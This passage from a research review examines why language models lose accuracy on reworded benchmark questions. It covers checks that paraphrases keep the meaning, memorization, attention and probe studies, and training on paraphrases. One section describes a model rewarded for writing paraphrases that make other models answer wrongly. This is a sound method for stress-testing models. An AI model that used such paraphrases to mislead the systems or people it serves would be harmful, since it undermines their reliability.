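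## How much of the drop comes from changed meaning rather than changed wording?

When Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in an MMLU question about Abraham Maslow, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Two of the wrong options, "Goal-setting" and "Expectancy-value", became "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit".

These are reasonable synonyms word by word, but "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory and "expectancy-value" is the name of another theory of motivation. Nobody calls either theory by its new name. The original item tests whether a model knows what Maslow's theory is called. To answer the reworded item, the model must also guess that "Ladder of necessities" is a disguised version of that name, which might make a psychology student hesitate too. The gold answer is still the best option, but the item has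 become harder in a way that has little to do with how users rephrase questions.

Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but it didn't in this item. They report no human check of the rewrites, so it's unclear how much of the 7.7-point average loss from synonyms on MMLU comes from items like this one.

The main objection to the claim that heavy rewording exposes fragile models is that heavier rewrites are more likely to change the question, so a larger drop may only reflect more faulty test items. Some evidence supports the premise. In *Lost in the Request*, 73.3% of the indirect rewrites of WorkBench tasks passed the check for unchanged intent, compared with at least 97.8% for each of the other nine styles. In the older test of semantic parsers, crowdworkers also rejected far more of the reorderings than of the word substitutions. The risk also depends on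 the task, since every indirect rewrite of the EnronQA questions passed.

### How researchers check the meaning

Most recent studies put their paraphrases through several checks, starting with the cheapest.

A program can compare the numbers and names in the original and the paraphrase. The one in *Lost in the Request* requires every number to appear but only flags missing capitalized words, because a paraphrase may legitimately refer to a person in another way. Such a check would wrongly reject the heavily reworded dinner request from the first section, where "7" became "seven", but wrongly accept a version that changed "at 7" to "after 7".

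One way to test whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning is to have a classifier check that each version entails the other. Alkaeed and colleagues used three classifiers and required at least two to score entailment at 0.85 or higher in both directions. They preferred this to embedding similarity, which can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close. Of their 2,000 reworded medical questions, 1,776 passed.

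A language model can judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning by reading both versions and answering yes or no. In *Lost in the Request*, the judge decides whether any correct answer to one version would also be correct for the other. Alkaeed and colleagues instead list what must stay the same, including symptoms, dosages and severity. A judge may miss the same changes in meaning as the paraphrase's writer, especially when one model both writes and judges the paraphrases, as GPT-4.1-mini did for Faghih and colleagues.

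**People.** Human annotators usually check a sample of what remains. The table compares four studies.

| Study | Who checked | What they had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Five annotators, about 1,250 pairs | Do the two questions ask exactly the same thing? | Agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% (GSM8K) to 98.0% (TruthfulQA) |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | One clinician, 1,776 rewordings | Is the clinical meaning exactly the same? | Accepted 99.2% |
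| *Lost in the Request* | Two of the researchers, 120 rewrites | Does the rewrite ask for the same information? | Agreed with each other on all 120 |
| Liu and colleagues (LAUG) | Annotators, 1,000 items | Is the dialogue act correct? | Accepted 97.7% |

These percentages measure different things. The 100% in the third row is how often two people agreed, and they may have agreed that some rewrites were faulty, so it isn't an acceptance rate. The standards also differ. The clinician had to reject a rewording that changed the severity of a symptom even if the diagnosis stayed the same, whereas LAUG's annotators could accept any change that the dialogue act doesn't record.

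High acceptance rates are also not guaranteed. In the OpenVLA robot study, a researcher rejected about a third of the paraphrases.

"Ladder of necessities" might well pass all of these checks. The phrase contains no numbers, entailment doesn't apply to a bare name, and a judge could reasonably say the words mean the same thing. A more direct check would be to have people who know the subject answer both versions. If their scores also fell, the problem would be in the reworded item.

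### What strict checks remove

Strict checks also discard good paraphrases. The two judging models used by Alkaeed and colleagues rejected 23 rewordings, and the clinician reinstated eight. The clinician didn't review the 224 rewordings that the entailment classifiers had already removed, so nobody knows how many were good.

A second judge gave Faghih and colleagues a similar problem on GSM8K. When they also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the average number per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, it fell to 4.4. Yet the stricter judge did less to reduce instability. GPT-4.1's majority mismatch fell from 3.1% to only 2.7%, compared with 2.0% when GPT-5 was the second judge. GPT-5.4-mini therefore probably rejected many paraphrases that were fine. (The comparison is rough, because a majority vote over fewer wordings is noisier.)

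A strict filter also makes the test easier if it tends to reject heavier paraphrases. *Lost in the Request* checked whether a person could plausibly have typed each rewrite. For the non-native style, it recorded the verdicts but didn't use them to filter rewrites, because that would have favored the mildest ones.

Researchers could study changed meaning the same way, by keeping the doubtful paraphrases, recording how many judges accepted each one, and reporting the drop separately for doubtful and undisputed items. If the drop were just as large for undisputed items that were reworded as heavily, changed meaning would be a poor explanation for it.

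### How large could the effect be?

Suppose a share m of the paraphrases changed meaning, and the model's accuracy on the original items is a. In the worst case, the model now gets all the faulty items wrong. If it had answered their originals correctly at its usual rate, then

part of the drop due to changed meaning ≤ m · a

This bound is rough. The true figure could reach m if every faulty paraphrase came from a question the model originally got right. It will often be lower, because a question's meaning can change without changing its answer.

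For LAUG, the share of paraphrases with changed meaning (m) is 2.3%. BERT scored 93.40 on the original MultiWOZ utterances and 4.89 points less on the paraphrases. Changed meaning could explain at most 0.023 × 93.40 = 2.15 points, or 44% of the drop, which leaves at least 2.74 points for changed wording. With a sample of 1,000 items, the 95% interval for m runs from about 1.5% to 3.4%. At the upper end, changed meaning could explain at most 3.2 of the 4.89 points.

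LAUG's scores are F1, not accuracy. F1 counts each part of a dialogue act separately, such as each slot and its value. If a model predicts as many parts as the gold answer contains, F1 equals the share of parts it gets right, so m should be the share of parts that are faulty. That share is below 2.3% if a typical faulty utterance has one wrong slot out of several. It could be higher if the faulty utterances have unusually many slots, most of them wrong.

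The bound is less reassuring for GPT-4.1 in the study by Faghih and colleagues. The table counts every disagreement between the annotators and the automatic checks as a changed meaning, which probably overstates how often the meaning changed.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy (a) | Disagreement (m) | Bound (m · a) | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 7.6% | 7.1 points | 4.3 points |
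| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 5.4% | 5.1 points | 3.9 points |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 3.1% | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |

The drop is larger than the bound only on TruthfulQA. On the other three benchmarks, faulty paraphrases could in principle explain all of it. They probably don't on GSM8K, where requiring a second judge raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7% and so lowered the bound to 2.2 points. Faghih and colleagues report that the relation between original and average accuracy stayed qualitatively the same with the second judge. If faulty items had caused most of the drop, it should have shrunk noticeably.

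The bound doesn't shrink as models improve. A model with 99% accuracy that handled every rewording perfectly could still appear to lose two points on a test with 2% faulty items. Faulty items can therefore account for a larger share of the measured drop in stronger models. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5's extra check removed a larger share of the mismatch in two stronger models than in Llama 3 8B.

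Researchers can get a better estimate by inspecting the failures instead of a random sample of paraphrases. In *Lost in the Request*, Claude Opus 5 classified 118 wrong answers, and one of the researchers then reviewed every label and changed 23. Of the 44 errors caused by rewriting, 9 (20%) involved items that were faulty or graded too strictly. These problems were nearly as common among the other 74 errors, accounting for 12 of them (16%).

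### Correct answers marked wrong

A paraphrase that preserves the meaning can still lower the score through the format failures described earlier. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates changed the instructions, answer-option labels and requested reply format, but mostly left the questions unchanged.

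The researchers compared common automatic scoring methods with a language-model judge. For multiple-choice questions, the automatic method picks the option the model gives the highest probability. This can fail when a template asks for a full sentence, because a model about to write "I have chosen option B" may give every bare letter a low probability, and the most probable letter may not be B. For questions about stories, the automatic method counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the gold answer is "50 years".

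On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which can't be right, because twelve scores spread over 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) Using the judge also made the rankings of the four open models much more consistent across templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

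A program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions can also help. On the MATH benchmark, its results were nearly as stable as those from a language-model judge.

Better scoring didn't make individual answers stable. Three students graded the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Changing the template therefore changed the result on about a quarter of the questions, although Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability. The study also doesn't show that models can cope with heavily reworded questions, because the questions stayed the same.

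This criticism applies most to the ARC tests that required a rigid reply format and to the semantic parsers whose output had to match the gold query exactly. Alkaeed and colleagues also scored answers by the probability of each letter, but they kept the instructions and answer format fixed, so the problem should be smaller. The criticism also applies less to Faghih and colleagues, who accepted a grade on factual questions only if at least three of four judging models agreed, and who treated equivalent numbers in math problems, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer.

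### Answers that change by chance

As noted earlier, some right answers would turn wrong on a second run even if the wording stayed the same. Let θ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly on any one run. If rewording has no effect at all, the expected share of right answers lost on a second run is

E[θ(1 − θ)] / E[θ]

With θ = 0.9 for every question, this is 10%.

A fair baseline would run the original wording as many times as there are paraphrases. *Lost in the Request* accounts for randomness by running each tool-using condition three times, including the original requests, and averaging the results before testing for significance.

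### A null result with 262 rewrites

Rewording can have no detectable effect when its meaning is strictly checked. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 285 dilemmas in which a person or animal faces little risk while an object is about to be damaged. In one, steady rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor, and the model must say which it would deal with first.

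Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each dilemma once. It had to keep the physical facts, the numbers and the order of the two options, and it could not add hazards or moral rules. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints, read naturally and changed the wording substantially. The researchers discarded any rewrite that either judge faulted on any point, which left 262. They inspected 50 of these and found no changed meanings, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of changed meanings could still be as high as about 6%.

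Four models answered each rewrite four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

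None of the changes is statistically significant. For the first three models, the intervals rule out average shifts of more than about nine points. The interval for Jev, a model built to make structured choices, is too wide to rule out a large shift.

The study measures choices that have no correct answer, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in these averages. The rewording was probably fairly light. In Li and colleagues' published example, 47 of the original's 67 words remain, an overlap of 0.70, compared with 0.17 for the heavily reworded dinner request. The result is good evidence that careful, moderate rewording need not shift a model's average behavior much, but it doesn't show what heavier paraphrases would do under equally strict checks.

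## Why do models fail on reworded inputs, and what reduces the loss?

Researchers don't yet know what causes most of the drop in scores. Memorizing test questions probably doesn't explain all of it, because scores also fall on questions the models are unlikely to have seen. Training on varied wordings is the most promising remedy. In one study, a model answered 6% of questions correctly in every wording before this training and 17% after it.

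There are at least four proposed causes, and more than one could be at work.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Memorized test items | Scores fall more on items the model saw in training than on new ones |
| Reliance on particular words | Replacing those words lowers scores more than other edits of the same size |
| Weak internal signals of truth | The signal fades as the wording becomes less familiar, and restoring it corrects the answer |
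| Attention drawn to altered words | Redirecting the attention corrects the answer |

An experiment that changes only the wording can show that wording affects the answer, but not why. To find out why, researchers have to change the suspected cause itself, such as the training data or the model's internal activity. Few have done so, and *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) notes that earlier findings about paraphrase are largely behavioral.

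### Memorized test items

Benchmarks are often public, so a model's training data may include the questions and answers. If the model memorized only the published wording, it would do worse on a paraphrase.

*Hubble* (2025) provides causal evidence that what a model memorizes can be tied to the wording it saw in training. The study inserted reworded MMLU questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models then did no better than guessing on the original wordings. Facts about people carried over better. The larger model picked out personal details 89% of the time after training on reworded biographies, compared with 100% after training on the originals.

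A drop in accuracy on paraphrases doesn't prove memorization, because a model that had never seen the questions could also struggle with unusual wording. *SPENCE* (2026), which tests models that turn questions into database queries, treats falling accuracy on more distant paraphrases as a possible sign of memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) calls such a drop the behavioral signature of memorization, yet GPT-4o scored higher on its paraphrased MMLU questions (67.7%) than on the originals (58.8%). Navarro Carranza more cautiously describes the drop on the ARC tests as consistent with both memorization and reliance on surface cues.

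Faghih and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the only cause, because rewording also turns many wrong answers right. It could still be a partial cause. Even without memorization, rewording would turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, but memorization could increase the number of right answers that become wrong.

A better test compares items the model saw in training with similar items it didn't:

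effect of memorized wording = drop on seen items − drop on unseen items

If accuracy fell by ten points on seen items and eight on unseen ones, memorized wording would explain only about two points.

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande, a test in which a model chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. All ten models lost between 6 and 12 points. When the researchers matched items to public training data, they found that memorization had a minimal effect, and scores also fell on a test set that the models had probably not seen. However, some of the drop could come from a change in scoring. The paraphrases moved the blank to the end of the sentence, so the researchers could no longer compare the probabilities of the words after it and instead compared the probabilities of the options themselves.

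*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested models on scientific sentences from a public training collection and on newer ones. For the models trained on that collection, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the two sets. But those models scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing, so any effect of memorization would have been hard to detect.

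A small drop doesn't prove that a model is free of memorization either. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's items with worked solutions. On MuSR, a reasoning test, training on exact copies and training on reworded versions each raised accuracy by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. This kind of benefit survives rewording, so a model trained on test material might show no drop on paraphrases. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates that the researchers had found in Olmo 3's training data.

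### Particular words and framings

Earlier results suggest that some words matter much more than others. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores far more than changing the syntax did, and a robot that could follow a long instruction failed when one noun changed. These experiments show which edits lower performance, but not what happens inside the model.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides causal evidence that a question's framing can change a model's answer. In a model that answers questions about medical images, the researchers found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that responds to whether a question asks if a finding is present or if it can be excluded. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output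 changes. In their main example, patching this feature recovered 28% of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, compared with 8% for control features. This evidence comes from a single example and leaves most of the shift unexplained.

Length and grammatical complexity seem to matter less. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a language model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. The paraphrases that caused wrong answers were similar in length and grammatical depth to those that didn't. The embedding of the question and answer together also moved further from the original when the paraphrase caused a failure. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a wrong answer itself changes the embedded text.

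### Internal signals of truth

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models represent truth less clearly when a statement's wording is unfamiliar. They gave ten open models true and false statements and trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two using the models' internal activity. They also asked the models directly whether each statement was true. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

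The researchers then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | all earlier tokens))

Perplexity is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

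On simple true-or-false statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the AUC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered set, so the failure of old probes on new text can't fully explain the decline. The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions the model had answered correctly, which suggests that a correct answer on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a robust internal representation.

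The weaker signal has only been correlated with wrong answers. The researchers weakened the signal by changing the text, but they didn't test whether restoring it improved the answers. Some of their results also don't fit the explanation well. Translation weakened the signal without measurably raising perplexity, and topics with more familiar wording weren't reliably more robust. With one type of probe, the signal declined fastest in the largest Llama model, although larger models generally lose a smaller share of their correct answers to rewording.

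Most of the alterations weren't natural paraphrases either. Haller and colleagues explain that it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that are unfamiliar enough but keep the original meaning.

### Attention to altered words

A model's attention mechanism determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether misspelled words receive too much attention. Swapping neighboring letters in a tenth of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%, while adding fillers such as "um" lowered it only to 84.0%. A misspelling breaks a word into unusual tokens, which often receive disproportionate attention.

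To test the cause directly, the researchers ran the models on misspelled math problems and copied in the attention pattern from the correctly spelled version, the original tokens, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered:

recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with misspellings) / (original accuracy − accuracy with misspellings)

| What they restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5 9B |
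|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Tokens only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

A negative number means the repair lowered accuracy. Redirecting attention without restoring the tokens lowered accuracy for every model, although the result for Mistral could be chance. Restoring both attention and tokens raised accuracy for three of the four models. Each figure comes from only 100 problems, and Qwen's are especially uncertain because its accuracy had fallen by only 14 points before the repair.

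This evidence is causal, but it comes from misspellings. A paraphrase usually uses ordinary words, which the model doesn't break into odd pieces, so in this respect it is more like the harmless fillers. The experiment would also be hard to repeat with heavy rewording, because it requires matching positions in the altered text to positions in the original.

### Training on more wordings

If models fail because they have seen too few ways of asking the same thing, training on more paraphrases should improve their performance even on paraphrases by other writers. A model that learns only the style of its training paraphrases should improve only on that style. Earlier results give reason for caution about expecting the broader improvement, because LAUG's extra training barely helped with real users' wording, and adding French and Russian back-translations to a dialogue tracker's training data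 did not help.

In *RoParQ*, Minjoon Choi trained three small models to check their answers against a paraphrase. Each training example included a question and a reworded version of it. Choi instructed the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer.

Choi's consistency score, XParaCon, is based on how much accuracy varies across three wordings of each question:

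XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A rise of one point means that the average deviation has halved.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: XParaCon | Math: accuracy | Math: XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

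On general knowledge, the average deviation fell by 26% for Llama, 12% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen. On math, Mistral became less consistent, and Llama became more consistent but less accurate.

Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated. Choi selected questions that this same Llama model reliably answered correctly in one or two of the three wordings, but not in all three. On questions selected this way, almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent.

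The trained models also received new instructions at test time to paraphrase before answering. Choi didn't try those instructions on the untrained models, so the instructions could account for some of the improvement. Although the test questions were new, the same two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains extend to paraphrases from other sources.

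### Training on wordings that cause failures

Yu and colleagues tried to find more useful training examples by searching for paraphrases that cause wrong answers. They started with about 7,000 factual questions that the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, and trained a second copy of that model to reword them. In the first stage, the writer earned a reward for keeping the meaning and for varying its wording. In the second, the reward was

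reward = 1 for unchanged meaning + 0 to 1 for variety + 1 or 2 for a wrong answer

The reward was zero if the meaning changed or the answer stayed right.

On the SimpleQuestions test set, a single paraphrase from this writer turned 40.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers into wrong ones, and 9.9% of GPT-5's. At least one of five paraphrases led GPT-5 to a wrong answer on 26.0% of the questions it had answered correctly. These figures don't represent ordinary use, because the writer's instructions suggested confusing styles such as double negatives and archaic language. Some of the paraphrases may also be faulty. In a check on TruthfulQA, the automatic judge accepted 87.5% of the paraphrases, and people accepted 83% of a sample.

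The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to answer paraphrases of this kind correctly. They tested it on questions from SimpleQuestions and PopQA, a second set of factual questions, reworded by four models. The table shows strict accuracy (right in every wording) and any-wording accuracy (right in at least one) before and after training.

| Writer of the test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions: strict | SimpleQuestions: any | PopQA: strict | PopQA: any |
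|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% | 7.9% → 11.1% | 26.2% → 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% | 9.2% → 12.9% | 24.5% → 23.0% |

Strict accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, and average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.2 points. Any-wording accuracy fell slightly in all eight. The model therefore seems to have become more consistent on questions it could already answer in some wordings, without learning many new facts.

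This is a stronger test than the one in *RoParQ*, because three of the four writers wrote none of the training paraphrases and the training didn't include PopQA. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3, wasn't fully independent, since it had judged the Hallucination-R1 writer's paraphrases during that writer's training. The test doesn't show that difficult paraphrases are better training material than ordinary ones, because Yu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on ordinary paraphrases or on the original questions. All the test paraphrases came from language models, so it is unclear how much the training would help with people's own wording.

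### Asking the model to reword the question

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and has it paraphrase the question before answering. Faghih and colleagues told seven models to write several paraphrases of each question, use them to work out what the user meant, and give one answer. The models could also answer "I don't know". The table shows the results on part of SimpleQA, without and with the paraphrasing step.

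| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |
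| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but five of those six also gave many more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 3.1 points in correct answers and 28.7 in wrong ones, which would leave most users worse off. Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, and its gain was small. The seventh model, GPT-4o, declined more questions.

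The method involves no training, so there are no training paraphrases to compare with the test. The researchers tried it only on the original wording of each question, so the experiment doesn't measure whether it makes answers more consistent across wordings.

### Choosing a helpful rewording for math problems

In *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested whether some rewordings of math problems help more than others. They defined twelve types, including shortening the text, changing the order of sentences, renaming variables and breaking a problem into steps. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and the solving model received five of them along with the original problem.

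One version used the same five types for every problem, chosen because they had worked best overall. Another used a small classifier, trained on 6,500 other problems from the MATH benchmark, to pick five types for each problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| Model | Original only | Same five types | Types chosen by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% |
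| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.1% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.3% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.2% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 66.4% | 68.7% |

Adding rewordings helped the weakest model most. Choosing them separately for each problem gained only 0.6 points on average over the fixed set. The paper's summary lists an extra 1.33 points for Llama 3.1 8B as the classifier's gain, but that figure matches the result for a set chosen in hindsight from the rewordings that had led to correct answers. The classifier itself did 0.7 points worse than the fixed set.

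Han and colleagues also tried the classifier on two other problem sets, with the same twelve types of rewording. On SVAMP, which has simpler word problems, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% and changed the other models' scores by at most 1.3 points. On the much harder AIME competition problems, four of the five models did worse with the classifier than with the original wording alone, but with only 30 problems, the losses could be due to chance.

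Some of the benefit on MATH may come from the rewrites helping with the solution. Breaking problems into steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on counting and probability from 14.0% to 23.7%, even when the prompt left out the original problem. GPT-4.1-mini has to choose the steps when it writes these versions, which is part of solving the problem.
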